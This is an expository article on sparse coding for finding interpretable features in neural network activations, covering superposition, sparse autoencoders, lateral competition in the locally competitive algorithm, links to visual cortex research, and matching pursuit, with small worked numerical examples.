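# Sparse coding with lateral competition for finding interpretable features in neural network activations

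## What does sparse coding look for in a network's activations?

Sparse coding describes data as a sum of a few elements from a large set, which an algorithm learns from the data. Vision scientists developed it in the 1990s to explain how cells in the visual cortex respond. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs, later applied it to language models. In some versions, elements that overlap suppress one another, a process called lateral competition, until a small set accounts for the data. Most interpretability work uses faster versions without lateral competition.

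The data are activation vectors. For each token (a word or part of one), every layer of a language model produces a list of numbers that later layers compute with. The list has 768 entries in BERT, a Google model from 2018, and 2,304 in Gemma-2-2B, a small open Google model. Single entries are often hard to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

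### Concepts as directions

Directions in the space of activation vectors may be a better unit than single entries. The classic evidence comes from word embeddings, the vectors that stand for words in a language model. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) recalls the best-known example, in which subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives the vector for "queen". Gender and royalty behave here like vectors that can be added and subtracted. The linear representation hypothesis generalises this, proposing that each concept has its own direction and that a vector carrying several concepts is the sum of their directions, each multiplied by how strongly the concept is present. The network may need a very nonlinear computation to work out whether a concept is present, but only the last step, from concepts to vector,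 has to be linear.

A feature is a direction of this kind together with the pattern of inputs on which it is active. The field has no settled definition of the word, and Elhage and colleagues considered three without insisting on any.

Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, tested additivity on an image-recognition network. They added the activation vectors for a picture of an elephant and a picture of a pink ball, then compared the sum with the vector for a picture of both. In ten further examples, the sums matched the vectors for the combined pictures significantly better than a baseline did, while sums of the raw pixels showed no such effect. Ten examples is a small sample, and the paper also lists cases that simple addition cannot handle. "Blue triangle and red square" and "blue square and red triangle" have the same four ingredients, so a plain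 sum gives them the same vector. An object's pose turns through a full circle, so it does not fit on a single straight direction.

### More features than dimensions

A space with 2,304 dimensions can hold at most 2,304 mutually perpendicular directions, but a language model presumably represents many more concepts than that. In superposition, a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so their directions cannot all be perpendicular.

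Elhage and colleagues showed that training can lead a network to store more features than it has dimensions. Their toy network compresses a list of *n* numbers into *m* dimensions, with *m* smaller than *n*, and is trained to rebuild the list. Its last step is a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Each number in the list is a true feature, since the experimenters built the data from it, and some features matter more to the training score than others. With five features, two dimensions and dense data, in which features are rarely zero, the network kept the two most important features at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were mostly zero, it stored extra ones by letting their directions overlap. A version without the ReLU never stored extra features this way.

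Sparsity limits the errors that overlap causes. An active feature makes other features look faintly active if their directions overlap with its own. When features are rarely active together, these errors seldom add up, and a ReLU with a negative bias can remove the small ones. "Toy Models of Superposition" calls it very unclear what carries over from toy models to real networks. Superposition remains a hypothesis for language models, though it would explain neurons like the one that responds to both citations and Korean.

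Sparse coding turns the hypothesis into a model of the data:

x = Φz + ε

Here x is the activation vector, with M entries. Φ is the dictionary, a table of K unit-length directions called atoms. The sparse code z is a list of K coefficients, nearly all zero, that give the weight of each atom in the sum. The term ε is noise. K is larger than M, often much larger. In *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow*, Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries of 16,384 to 524,288 atoms on the 2,304-dimensional vectors of Gemma-2-2B.

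Both Φ and z are unknown. With more atoms than dimensions, countless codes rebuild the same x exactly, and only the demand for sparsity picks among them. The usual way to impose it is to minimise

‖x − Φz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where the first term is the squared error of the reconstruction, ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, and λ sets the price of activity. Classical algorithms alternate between two jobs. They hold the dictionary fixed and find a code for each vector (inference), then hold the codes fixed and adjust the dictionary (learning).

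### Interference and explaining away

Inference is hard even for someone who already has the right dictionary. The obvious method is to score each atom by how well it matches the vector, which means taking the dot product of the two. Leave out the noise and write x as the sum of its active atoms, φⱼ times zⱼ. The score of atom i is then

φᵢ · x = Σⱼ (φᵢ · φⱼ) zⱼ

In the term where j equals i, the atom meets itself. Its length is one, so φᵢ · φᵢ = 1 and that term is simply zᵢ. Separating it from the rest gives

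φᵢ · x = zᵢ + Σ₍ⱼ≠ᵢ₎ (φᵢ · φⱼ) zⱼ

The score for atom i is the coefficient we want plus interference from the other active atoms. The interference is the sum, over those atoms, of each atom's activity times its overlap with atom i.

The atoms a = (1, 0), b = (0.6, 0.8) and c = (0, 1) show how overlap between atoms can make dot-product scores misleading. If only a is active, with coefficient 1, the scores are 1 for a, 0.6 for b and 0 for c, so b looks fairly active even though it is inactive. When a and c are both active with coefficient 1, the vector is (1, 1) and the scores are 1, 1.4 and 1, so b gets the highest score even though it is the only inactive atom.

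If the atoms overlap but are linearly independent, one fixed linear correction can remove the interference between them for every input. No such correction exists when there are more atoms than dimensions (K > M), so the right adjustment depends on which atoms are active for a given input.

The adjustment needed here is known in probability theory as explaining away, where support for one explanation drops once another accounts for the same evidence. For example, wet grass could be due to rain or a sprinkler. In the online tutorial *A Brief Introduction to Graphical Models and Bayesian Networks*, the probability of rain given wet grass is 0.71 and that of the sprinkler is 0.43. Learning that it rained lowers the sprinkler's probability to 0.19, though part of this drop occurs because cloudy weather affects both rain and sprinkler use in the tutorial's model. Vafaii and colleagues add a wet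 roof to the example. A sprinkler on the lawn does not wet the roof, so the wet roof is not direct evidence about the sprinkler, but it lowers the sprinkler's probability by making rain more likely.

Overlapping atoms can be alternative explanations for the same part of a vector, just as rain and a sprinkler are alternative explanations for wet grass. In the example where only a is active, subtracting a from the vector leaves nothing, so the score of b drops from 0.6 to zero. Lateral competition makes this correction for all atoms at once, with each active atom suppressing the others in proportion to its activity and their overlap.

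The penalty on ‖z‖₁ does not always favour the atoms that made the vector. For example, the vector (1, 1) was made as a + c, but it also equals 0.25a + 1.25b exactly. Both descriptions use two atoms, but the coefficients sum to 2 in the first and 1.5 in the second, so the penalty favours the second.

### From image patches to language models

*Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (Olshausen and Field, 1996) reports the method's founding experiment, which trained 192 atoms on patches of 16 × 16 pixels from ten photographs of natural scenery. The learning rule optimized only for faithful reconstruction and a sparse code. Most of the learned atoms were small, oriented, edge-like patterns, much like those that drive simple cells in the primary visual cortex. The equation for each coefficient combined the match between atom and image, a term that pushed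 weak activity towards zero, and a lateral competition term that subtracted the activity of the other atoms, weighted by their overlap. Before using photographs, Olshausen and Field tested the algorithm on artificial images built from known components, and it recovered the components even when they were not at right angles.

In *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, Olshausen and Field (1997) noted that when a dictionary has more atoms than dimensions, a sparse code uses only the atoms needed for a given input, so an atom's response is not a purely linear function of that input. They suggested that this could explain the weak nonlinearities that physiologists measure in simple cells.

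In the 2010s, several groups applied sparse methods to word embeddings. In a 2015 study that Klindt and colleagues review, people tried to pick the odd word out of lists built from the dimensions of an embedding. They succeeded 57% of the time with the raw dimensions and 71% with the sparse ones.

In *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021) applied the method to the activation vectors of a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. They learned one dictionary for all twelve layers of BERT, allowed only non-negative coefficients, and computed each code with FISTA, an algorithm that improves the code in many small steps. One atom represented "left" in the sense of departing. At the input layer, its coefficient was no higher for the verb than for other uses of "left". By layer 4, the coefficient alone could be used to distinguish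 the verb from other uses with an F1 score (a balance of misses and false alarms) of 96.5%, compared with 96.3% for a BERT model trained specifically to label parts of speech. Other atoms responded to more surprising patterns, such as measurements followed by a conversion in brackets, and repeated text.

FISTA has to run again for every vector. In 2023 Bricken and colleagues, and independently Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues, used a method that needs less compute, the sparse autoencoder (SAE). Bricken and colleagues trained theirs on 8 billion activation vectors from a transformer with one layer and 512 neurons, with dictionaries of up to 131,072 atoms. They had first tried several classical methods, which they dropped partly because of scale. They also worried that iterative methods might be "too strong" and recover features that the network cannot extract from its own activations. Within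 a year Anthropic and OpenAI had trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4, respectively.

### The standard sparse autoencoder

An SAE replaces the search for a code with a formula. In the notation of Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, its basic form is

h = ReLU(W_E x + b_E)

x̂ = W_D h + b_D

The one-pass encoder computes the code h in a single step. It multiplies the activation vector x by a matrix, adds an offset for each atom and sets negative results to zero. The decoder then sums the atoms, which are the columns of W_D, weighted by h, to produce the reconstruction x̂. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder together to minimise ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁, the same trade-off between error and activity as in classical sparse coding.

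The penalty on ‖h‖₁ also pushes every coefficient below its proper value. TopK SAEs avoid this by dropping the penalty, keeping the K largest encoder outputs and setting all others to zero (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*). Here K is the number of outputs kept, not the size of the dictionary.

Neither encoder has anything like the 1996 overlap term. In the ReLU encoder, each coefficient depends only on one weighted sum of the input, so no atom's activity affects another's. In the TopK encoder, atoms compete for a limited number of places, but the ranking ignores whether they overlap, so two nearly identical atoms can both be kept for responding to the same part of the input. For example, if the encoder scored atoms by plain dot products, a TopK SAE that keeps two atoms would activate both a and b when given the vector a = (1, 0).

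Training an SAE can partly correct for overlap between atoms, because overlap affects the reconstruction error. It can shift the encoder's weights away from the atoms that most often interfere, but this shift is the same for every input, while the interference depends on which atoms are active. How much this matters in practice has to be measured.

### How researchers score a dictionary

Variance explained is the share of the variation in the activation vectors that the reconstruction captures. Olshausen and Field's error of 10% of the image variance corresponds to 90% explained. L0 is the number of atoms with nonzero coefficients for one input, usually averaged over many inputs. Comparing variance explained between codes is fair only at similar L0, because a code with more active atoms can nearly always reconstruct better.

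When the true features are known, researchers can compare the learned atoms with them directly. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) defines the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which pairs learned atoms with true directions one to one and averages the absolute cosine similarity of the pairs. Cosine similarity is the dot product of two directions of length one, so a perfect dictionary scores 1. Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so MCC can only be used on synthetic data.

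For real models, the substitute tests start from concepts people chose in advance. Sparse probing picks the one or few coefficients that best separate texts with a given property from texts without it, trains a simple classifier on those coefficients alone, and reports its accuracy. RAVEL tests interventions, in which an experimenter moves some of the coefficients for "Tokyo" into the code for "Paris", puts the rebuilt vector back into the model and lets the model continue the text. The cause score measures how often the intervention changes the targeted attribute, for example by making the model place Paris in Japan. The isolation score measures how well the intervention preserves other attributes, such as French being the language of Paris.

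Chanin ran these tests five times on one unchanged SAE to measure how much the scores vary by chance. For single-coefficient probing on a suite of 113 datasets, a difference of 0.004 between two single runs is enough to be reliable. For RAVEL's cause score, the difference must be at least 0.075, which is larger than many of the gaps researchers report between methods.

A high reconstruction score doesn't guarantee that a dictionary helps explain the model. Karvonen and colleagues give the extreme example of an SAE of unlimited width that keeps a separate atom for every activation vector. Its L0 is 1 and its reconstruction is perfect, yet it offers no insight into the model. Real dictionaries are far from that extreme, but their training also rewards only compact reconstruction and ignores what later layers do with the vector. Bricken and colleagues asked whether models are in some fundamental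 sense composed of features or whether features are "just a convenient post-hoc description". They took no side, though they found similar features in different models and counted that as a sign of some existence beyond any one network. Their question applies equally to dictionaries learned with and without competition, because a good sparse description of a network's activations may not describe what the network does.

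## How does lateral competition choose which features are active?

The locally competitive algorithm (LCA), which Christopher Rozell and colleagues published in 2008, finds a sparse code by simulating a network of simple units. Each unit stands for one dictionary atom, and active units inhibit the units whose atoms overlap with theirs. Once the network settles, the remaining activity is the sparse code. Neuroscientists have used LCA as a model of the visual cortex, and engineers have run it on chips that imitate neurons.

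### From an energy to a network

LCA minimises the usual trade-off between error and activity, in the form of an energy:

E(z) = ½‖x − Φz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The ½ simplifies the derivatives and only changes the scale of λ. Rozell's original version allows coefficients of either sign. Many later versions keep them at zero or above, as sparse autoencoders do, so ‖z‖₁ is their sum.

The slope of the energy along one coefficient shows whether raising that coefficient would help. For an active atom i, the slope is

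∂E/∂zᵢ = −φᵢ · (x − Φz) + λ

The bracketed term is the residual, the part of the activation vector that the current code does not reconstruct. Raising zᵢ lowers the energy as long as the atom's match with the residual is greater than λ.

Ordinary gradient descent would change zᵢ directly. LCA gives each atom an internal state uᵢ, its potential, and computes the coefficient from it with a threshold:

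zᵢ = max(0, uᵢ − λ)

For an active atom this means that λ = uᵢ − zᵢ. To get the LCA equation, we replace λ in the slope with uᵢ − zᵢ, write out Φz atom by atom, and let the potential move downhill:

τ duᵢ/dt = φᵢ · x − uᵢ − Σ₍ⱼ≠ᵢ₎ (φᵢ · φⱼ) zⱼ

For all atoms at once, this is

τ du/dt = Φᵀx − u − (ΦᵀΦ − I)z

The time constant τ sets the speed. The drive, Φᵀx, is the list of dot-product scores. The leak, −u, pulls each potential back towards zero, so without inhibition every potential would settle at its score. The last term, the lateral competition, subtracts the interference from each score, using the network's current coefficients as estimates of the true ones. In this term, ΦᵀΦ is the table of overlaps between atoms, and subtracting the identity matrix I removes each atom's overlap with itself.

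Only atoms above the threshold affect others. The overlap between two atoms is the same in both directions, but inhibition also depends on how active the inhibiting atom is, so a strongly active atom suppresses a weakly active one more than the reverse. If two atoms point in partly opposite directions, their overlap is negative and they excite each other.

When the potentials stop changing, each one equals

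uᵢ = φᵢ · (x − Σ₍ⱼ≠ᵢ₎ φⱼzⱼ)

An atom stays active only if its match with what the other active atoms leave unexplained exceeds the threshold λ, however well it matches the whole activation vector.

### An example with three atoms

Suppose the dictionary has the atoms φ₁ = (1, 0), φ₂ = (0, 1) and φ₃ = (0.8, 0.6), and the input is (0.8, 0.6), which is the third atom alone. The first two atoms are perpendicular, and they overlap with the third by 0.8 and 0.6. With λ = 0.1 and all potentials starting at zero, LCA gives these values:

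| Atom | Score | Coefficient after 5τ | Final potential | Final coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| φ₁ = (1, 0) | 0.8 | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0 |
| φ₂ = (0, 1) | 0.6 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0 |
| φ₃ = (0.8, 0.6) | 1.0 | 0.56 | 1.0 | 0.9 |

LCA keeps only the third atom, whereas a one-pass rule that keeps every atom with a score above 0.5 would activate all three. The third atom's coefficient of 0.9 inhibits φ₁ by 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, leaving a potential of 0.08, and inhibits φ₂ by 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, leaving 0.06. Both potentials are below the threshold of 0.1.

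The coefficient of φ₃ is 0.9 instead of 1.0 because the threshold subtracts λ from every active potential. Sparse autoencoders that penalise ‖h‖₁ shrink their coefficients in the same way.

The network takes a long time to reach this answer. After a few time constants, all three atoms are active and together explain most of the vector. Since φ₃ = 0.8φ₁ + 0.6φ₂, the network can then replace the first two atoms with the third without changing the reconstruction. This lowers the sum of the coefficients, because one unit of φ₃ replaces 1.4 units of the others, but with λ at 0.1 the energy falls only slightly and the shift is slow. The second atom becomes inactive after about 20τ and the first after about 22τ. If the network were stopped at 10τ, it would still have three active features, although the input contains only one.

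Users of LCA therefore have to choose how long to run it. In *Convolutional Sparse Coding via the Locally Competitive Algorithm on Loihi 2*, Kasenbacher, Ruepp and Ecke (2026) coded images on a brain-inspired Intel chip and chose a deliberately cautious 1,000 steps for every run. The dictionary also affects the time needed. In *Adaptive Approach for Sparse Representations Using the Locally Competitive Algorithm for Audio*, Bahadi, Rouat and Plourde (2021) compared standard sound filters with filters they had adapted to recordings of spoken digits. On one recording of the word "eight", the adapted filters had by step 46 matched the error and sparsity of the standard filters at the end of a 2,048-step run.

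### Does the network always settle?

Units that inhibit one another could in principle switch on and off forever. Rozell and colleagues had shown only that the energy never rises while LCA runs. In *Convergence and Rate Analysis of Neural Networks for Sparse Approximation*, Balavoine, Romberg and Rozell (2011) proved that the coefficients approach a set of resting points from any starting point. With the ‖z‖₁ penalty, these resting points are minima of the energy. If there is only one minimum, as there is for most dictionaries, the network converges to it. They also proved that the support stops changing after a finite time, as long as no potential settles exactly at the threshold.

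The speed of convergence depends on how the atoms overlap. According to *Convergence and Rate Analysis of Neural Networks for Sparse Approximation*, the distance to the solution shrinks at least as fast as e^(−(1−δ)t/τ), up to a constant factor. Here δ measures how far the atoms active along the way, together with those active at the end, are from being perpendicular, and it is 0 when they are perpendicular. There is no guaranteed rate once δ reaches 1, which happens whenever these atoms are linearly dependent. The three atoms in the example lie in one plane and are all active early on, so the theorem gives no rate for that case. Dictionaries for language models have many more atoms than dimensions, but only a small share of the atoms is active at once, so whether the guarantee applies depends on which atoms become active as the network converges.

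Centorrino, Gokhale and colleagues (2023), in *Positive Competitive Networks for Sparse Reconstruction*, studied a close relative of LCA whose states are never negative and so can represent neurons' firing rates. They proved that the network's distance from the solution falls at least linearly at first and then exponentially. LCA behaves similarly in the example, drifting slowly at constant speed and then quickly approaching the final code.

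The energy usually has a single minimum, but not when the dictionary contains duplicate atoms. If φ₃ appears twice, every way of dividing 0.9 between the two copies gives the same energy. Starting from zero, the copies rise together and both end at 0.45. Inhibition therefore does not keep exact duplicates from being active together, although Balavoine and colleagues write that it does so for units with the same information.

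These theorems are about the energy, not about which atoms produced the vector. When an input contains two atoms, the lowest-energy code can use the wrong pair, as happened earlier with the penalty and the vector (1, 1).

### ISTA, FISTA and the hard threshold

Other algorithms minimise the same energy without imitating neurons. The iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm (ISTA) repeats one update:

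z ← max(0, z + ηΦᵀ(x − Φz) − ηλ)

Each update moves the code a step of size η in the direction that reduces the reconstruction error, then subtracts ηλ and sets negative results to zero. FISTA, the fast version, adds momentum by extrapolating from the last two codes. After k steps, its energy is above the minimum by at most an amount proportional to 1/k², compared with 1/k for ISTA.

Training slides from Intel derive LCA from ISTA. The connection is easiest to see with η = 1, where ISTA becomes

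z ← max(0, Φᵀx − (ΦᵀΦ − I)z − λ)

This is LCA with potentials that jump straight to their targets instead of moving there gradually. ISTA therefore contains the same inhibition by overlap, although the inhibition is only implicit in the residual of its usual formula. The codes that Yun and colleagues computed for BERT with FISTA also resulted from competition between overlapping atoms.

If the minimum is unique and the runs are long enough, all three algorithms give the same code. The dictionary and λ determine which features are active, and the choice of algorithm affects the computing time. ISTA also has the same slow stretch in the example. With η = ½, its first step gives (0.35, 0.25, 0.45), and it needs about forty more steps to bring the coefficient of φ₂ to zero.

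A hard threshold does change the answer. It leaves any potential above λ unchanged and sets the others to zero, which is roughly equivalent to penalizing the number of active atoms. Bahadi and colleagues used it in their work on speech. In the example, it allows the network to rest at (0, 0, 1), with no shrinkage. However, the energy now has several local minima, so the network can get stuck. The code (0.4, 0.3, 0.5) is also a resting point and reconstructs the input perfectly. Starting from zero with λ = 0.1, the network ends up very near that code, with all three atoms active. With λ = 0.5, φ₃ crosses the threshold first and keeps the other atoms below it, so the network settles at (0, 0, 1).

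The convergence theorems of Balavoine and colleagues apply only when a coefficient grows smoothly from zero as its potential crosses λ, so they don't cover the hard threshold. A researcher who uses a hard threshold to avoid shrinkage therefore has to check whether the active features depend on the starting point.

### Learning the dictionary

Once the network has settled on a code, the learning step moves each atom by

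Δφᵢ = η(x − Φz) zᵢ

which is the residual times the atom's activity, with η now standing for the learning rate. This is a step of gradient descent on the energy with the code held fixed. Paiton, Frye and colleagues (2020), in *Selectivity and robustness of sparse coding networks*, averaged the step over 100 inputs at a time. Implementations usually rescale the atoms to length one after each step, since otherwise the atoms could grow without limit, and longer atoms need smaller coefficients, which cost less.

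Inactive atoms don't change, so competition also decides which atoms learn from which inputs. In the example, only φ₃ is active, and the residual (0.08, 0.06) points in the same direction as φ₃. The update therefore only lengthens φ₃, and rescaling undoes it, leaving the dictionary unchanged. If we used the raw scores (0.8, 0.6, 1.0) as the code, the reconstruction would be (1.6, 1.2), twice the input. The residual would then be (−0.8, −0.6), and the same rule would tilt φ₁ and φ₂ away from φ₃, even if both already matched true features. Sparse autoencoders avoid an error this crude because they also train the encoder.

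### What visual neuroscience found

Olshausen and Field found that learned atoms resemble the receptive fields of simple cells in the primary visual cortex (V1). A cell's receptive field is the pattern of light that drives it. *A Sparse Coding Model with Synaptically Local Plasticity and Spiking Neurons* (Zylberberg, Murphy and DeWeese, 2011) extended this match using a network of spiking neurons in which each connection learns only from information available at that connection. Trained on natural images, the network reproduced the full variety of simple-cell receptive fields.

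Hunt, Dayan and Goodhill (2013), in *Sparse Coding Can Predict Primary Visual Cortex Receptive Field Changes*, trained three sparse coding models on input that imitated six abnormal visual conditions in which animals had been raised. In every condition, the models' receptive fields changed in much the same way as the animals'. All three models did about equally well, so the result supports sparse coding in general rather than one way of computing the code. Similarly, if a dictionary learned with LCA from a language model's activations contains recognisable concepts, this suggests that the activations have sparse structure, but a method without lateral competition might have found the same concepts.

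Responses that depend on context are more direct evidence of competition. Some V1 cells show end-stopping, meaning they respond strongly to a short bar but less when the bar extends beyond their receptive field. The extra length would not change the response of a unit that only computes a dot product with its receptive field. In *Visual Nonclassical Receptive Field Effects Emerge from Sparse Coding*, Zhu and Rozell (2013) trained a dictionary on natural scenes, ran LCA with it and repeated classic experiments on 72 of the model's units, some of which showed end-stopping. The atom that matches a short bar describes it best, but other atoms describe a long bar better, and their units suppress the first atom's unit.

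Zhu and Rozell also compared the model's units with populations of cells. Surround suppression is a drop in response as a striped pattern grows beyond the cell's receptive field. In cats, most cells showed little suppression and a few showed a lot, and the model's units had a similar distribution. In macaques, the strength of suppression hardly depended on contrast. The mean difference on a suppression index was 0.06 in macaques and 0.02 in the model. The model was a weaker match for the growth of receptive fields at low contrast. Its average growth ratio was 1.16, below the values usually measured.

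Zhu and Rozell didn't tune the model to each effect, which makes the range of matches more convincing. But they did use a sparser setting to reproduce studies that had found unusually strong surround suppression, so matching the amount of suppression is a weaker test of the model than producing suppression at all.

If these results hold for language models, a feature should weaken when a larger pattern appears and the dictionary has an overlapping atom for that pattern. For example, an atom for digits might be active on isolated numbers but inactive within dates if another atom represents dates. The activation vector could still contain information about digits even when the digit atom is inactive.

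*Constrained inference in sparse coding reproduces contextual effects* raises an objection to this account of V1. Most observed contextual effects involve stimuli that extend far beyond the recorded cell's input field. In LCA, atoms that don't overlap don't directly influence each other, so LCA's competition can explain only the small part of these effects caused by nearby surroundings. A fuller model would need direct interactions between cells with separate input fields.

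Competition is similarly local in language models. LCA normally codes one activation vector at a time, and only overlapping atoms inhibit each other directly. A word far back in the text can therefore affect a feature's activity only by changing the activation vector that the network computes.

### Selectivity

Competition also makes units more selective. A one-pass unit responds equally to all inputs with the same weighted sum, and these inputs form a flat surface. In the example, the input (1.25, 0) consists only of φ₁, but its dot product with φ₃ is 1.0, the same as when the input is φ₃ itself. No threshold on the dot product can tell these two inputs apart. LCA gives φ₃ a coefficient of 0.9 when the input is φ₃. When the input is (1.25, 0), φ₁ takes the value 1.15 and lowers the potential of φ₃ to 0.08, so φ₃ gets a coefficient of zero.

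Paiton and colleagues measured this effect in LCA networks trained on natural images. They examined the responses of 100 units, each in 600 two-dimensional slices through the space of images, presenting 54 million images for each dictionary size. In nearly all the slices relevant to the data, the surfaces of equal response curved away from the origin, so a unit's response dropped as the image moved away from its preferred pattern. The curvature increased with the number of atoms. The LCA units were also more sharply tuned than one-pass units for both striped patterns and natural images.

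The same geometry protected the network against adversarial perturbations, which are small changes to an input designed to alter a network's output as much as possible. In a one-pass network, these changes can be meaningless to a human viewer. Paiton and colleagues found that LCA resisted them better, and that those that succeeded tended to lie along directions in which images really vary.

For model activations, this predicts that LCA features will have fewer false alarms from other atoms. A researcher could test it by shifting an activation vector at right angles to an atom, towards a competing atom. The vector's dot product with the first atom would stay the same, while that atom's LCA coefficient should fall. However, selectivity doesn't show that the atom is right, because a unit can respond very selectively to a direction that the network never uses.

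In *The Interpretable Dictionary in Sparse Coding*, Kim, Onweller and colleagues (2020) made a more direct case for interpretability. They trained LCA with 128 atoms and a feed-forward autoencoder with 128 filters on 1,000 information graphics, such as bar charts. For one image patch, LCA used 5 atoms, while all 128 of the autoencoder's filters responded. LCA's atoms were also easier to match with parts of a chart, such as a diagonal red line. But the paper describes no sparsity penalty for the autoencoder, so the comparison doesn't separate the effects of competition and sparsity. A modern sparse autoencoder would be a much stronger baseline.

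### Does the cortex really do this?

Sparse and selective responses alone don't show that neurons compete according to their overlap. In *Selectivity and Sparseness in Randomly Connected Balanced Networks*, Pehlevan and Sompolinsky (2014) simulated spiking neurons with random connections. Strong connections amplified the differences between inputs, and inhibition cancelled their average. The neurons became highly selective, and few responded to any one stimulus, even though their connections were not matched to their preferences.

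Responses in ferret V1 become less sparse as the animals mature, although one would expect a network that is learning a sparse code to become sparser. Zylberberg and DeWeese (2013), in *Sparse Coding Models Can Exhibit Decreasing Sparseness while Learning Sparse Codes*, showed that some sparse coding models also become less sparse as they learn. This removes the contradiction, but it also makes a trend in sparseness poor evidence for or against the theory that V1 learns a sparse code.

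The biological details are also uncertain. LCA needs connections whose strengths match the overlaps between receptive fields, and Centorrino and colleagues point out that its states can become negative, unlike firing rates. The strongest argument for competition in V1 is that a single model with one objective reproduces many contextual effects, though mainly those that arise close to the receptive field.

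Evidence from the cortex can show that competition is a useful way to read a sparse code, but even conclusive evidence would not show that a language model reads its own activations that way. Inhibition between neurons would be part of the brain's own computation, whereas in interpretability research, the researcher's software runs the competition after the network has produced the activation vector.

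### A feature's activity depends on the rest of the dictionary

Suppose we remove φ₃ from the example and keep the input at (0.8, 0.6). LCA then assigns coefficients of 0.7 to φ₁ and 0.5 to φ₂. If we put φ₃ back, both coefficients drop to zero, even though φ₁, φ₂ and the input haven't changed. For model activations, the most important prediction from competition is that the strength of a feature's response depends on which other atoms are available.

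Belsten, Frady and Olshausen (2026), in *Emergence of unique hues from sparse coding of color in natural scenes*, studied a case small enough to see this happen. They described over 225 million pixels from 503 natural images by the responses of the eye's three types of cone cell, so each data point had three numbers. After putting the three dimensions on a common scale, they used a non-negative LCA to learn dictionaries of four to eight atoms. The five-atom dictionary had atoms for red, yellow-green, blue, black and white. With six atoms, green got its own atom, which took over part of a range that a single atom had covered before. The yellow-green atom moved towards yellow, and the blue atom moved towards the middle of the blues. With seven atoms, black split into a brownish and a bluish dark colour.

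These changes come from both learning, which moves the atoms, and inference, in which they compete with different atoms. All five dictionaries can represent the whole colour space, but they divide it differently. Belsten and colleagues focus on the one with six atoms because it matches the four hues that people tend to see as unmixed, along with black and white. They showed that it represents the data more efficiently than two other sets of six atoms. That comparison supports the directions of the six atoms but doesn't show whether six is the right number. Researchers choosing a dictionary size for a language model's activations have no equivalent of human colour perception to guide them.

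The study also shows that competition can affect the relations between features. When the researchers replaced LCA with dot products followed by a ReLU, the red and green atoms were both active for some colours. With LCA they were practically never active together. The sparsity penalty caused this, because it is high when both atoms are used to describe a colour. Inhibition did not, since the two atoms point in partly opposite directions and therefore excite each other. If two LCA features never occur together in a language model's activations, the penalty may be responsible, and the network may not represent the two concepts as mutually exclusive.

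A feature consists partly of its pattern of activity, and under competition that pattern depends partly on the other atoms in the dictionary. With LCA, adding an atom can immediately make an existing feature inactive on many inputs, whereas in a trained one-pass encoder with a plain ReLU, the activity of existing atoms stays the same until someone retrains the encoder. When a feature becomes inactive this way, it doesn't mean that the network represents the concept on fewer inputs than before. To find out how much competitors affect a feature, a researcher can remove them one at a time, rerun inference on the same activation vectors, and check which inputs activate the feature again.

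## How does matching pursuit choose features one at a time?

Matching pursuit (MP) builds a sparse code by adding one atom at a time. It picks the atom that best matches the input, subtracts that atom's contribution and repeats the search on the remainder. Stéphane Mallat and Zhifeng Zhang published the method in 1993 for analysing signals such as sound, and in 2025 interpretability researchers used it as the encoder of a sparse autoencoder. In LCA, all atoms compete at the same time until the network settles, whereas MP selects them in sequence and never removes one it has selected.

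Trying every combination of atoms is impractical, since a dictionary of 16,384 atoms offers about 4 × 10³⁵ ways to choose ten. Davis, Mallat and Zhang (1994), in *Adaptive time-frequency decompositions*, point out that finding the best code is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case quickly. Matching pursuit instead uses a greedy algorithm, which makes the choice that helps most at each step without looking ahead.

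### The steps

At the start, the residual r is the whole activation vector x, and every coefficient is zero. MP then repeats four steps:

1. Compute the dot product φᵢ · r for every atom.
2. Pick the atom j whose dot product has the largest absolute value.
3. Add φⱼ · r to the coefficient zⱼ.
4. Subtract (φⱼ · r)φⱼ from r.

The loop ends after a set number of picks, or once the residual is small enough.

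The last section's example is a best case for MP. The dictionary was φ₁ = (1, 0), φ₂ = (0, 1) and φ₃ = (0.8, 0.6), and the input was φ₃. The scores are 0.8, 0.6 and 1, so MP picks φ₃ with a coefficient of 1. The residual is then zero, so the algorithm stops after one pick. LCA reached the same atom much more slowly and with a shrunken coefficient.

Step 4 is where the atoms compete. Subtracting the chosen atom changes the score of every atom that overlaps with it:

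φᵢ · r_new = φᵢ · r − (φᵢ · φⱼ)(φⱼ · r)

The second term is the overlap between the two atoms times the activity of the chosen one, which is exactly the inhibition in LCA. In MP, however, an atom inhibits only the atoms chosen after it.

### Why the residual shrinks

Since the atoms have length one, the dot product φⱼ · r is the coefficient that brings φⱼ as close to the residual as possible. Once MP has subtracted that much of the atom, the new residual is perpendicular to it:

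φⱼ · r_new = φⱼ · r − (φⱼ · r)(φⱼ · φⱼ) = 0

The old residual is therefore the hypotenuse of a right triangle, with the subtracted part and the new residual as the other two sides. By Pythagoras,

‖r_new‖² = ‖r‖² − (φⱼ · r)²

Each pick shortens the residual unless all the dot products are zero, in which case no atom in the dictionary can shorten it. Mallat (2009), in *Redundant Dictionaries and Pursuit Algorithms*, derives the selection rule from the same equation, because the atom with the largest absolute dot product leaves the shortest residual.

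How fast the residual shrinks depends on how well the atoms cover the space. Some direction is worst placed, in the sense that even its best-matching atom has a low cosine similarity with it. Call that similarity c. Sturm, Shynk and colleagues (2008), in *Dark Energy in Sparse Atomic Estimations*, reproduce Mallat and Zhang's result that after n picks

‖r‖² ≤ (1 − c²)ⁿ ‖x‖²

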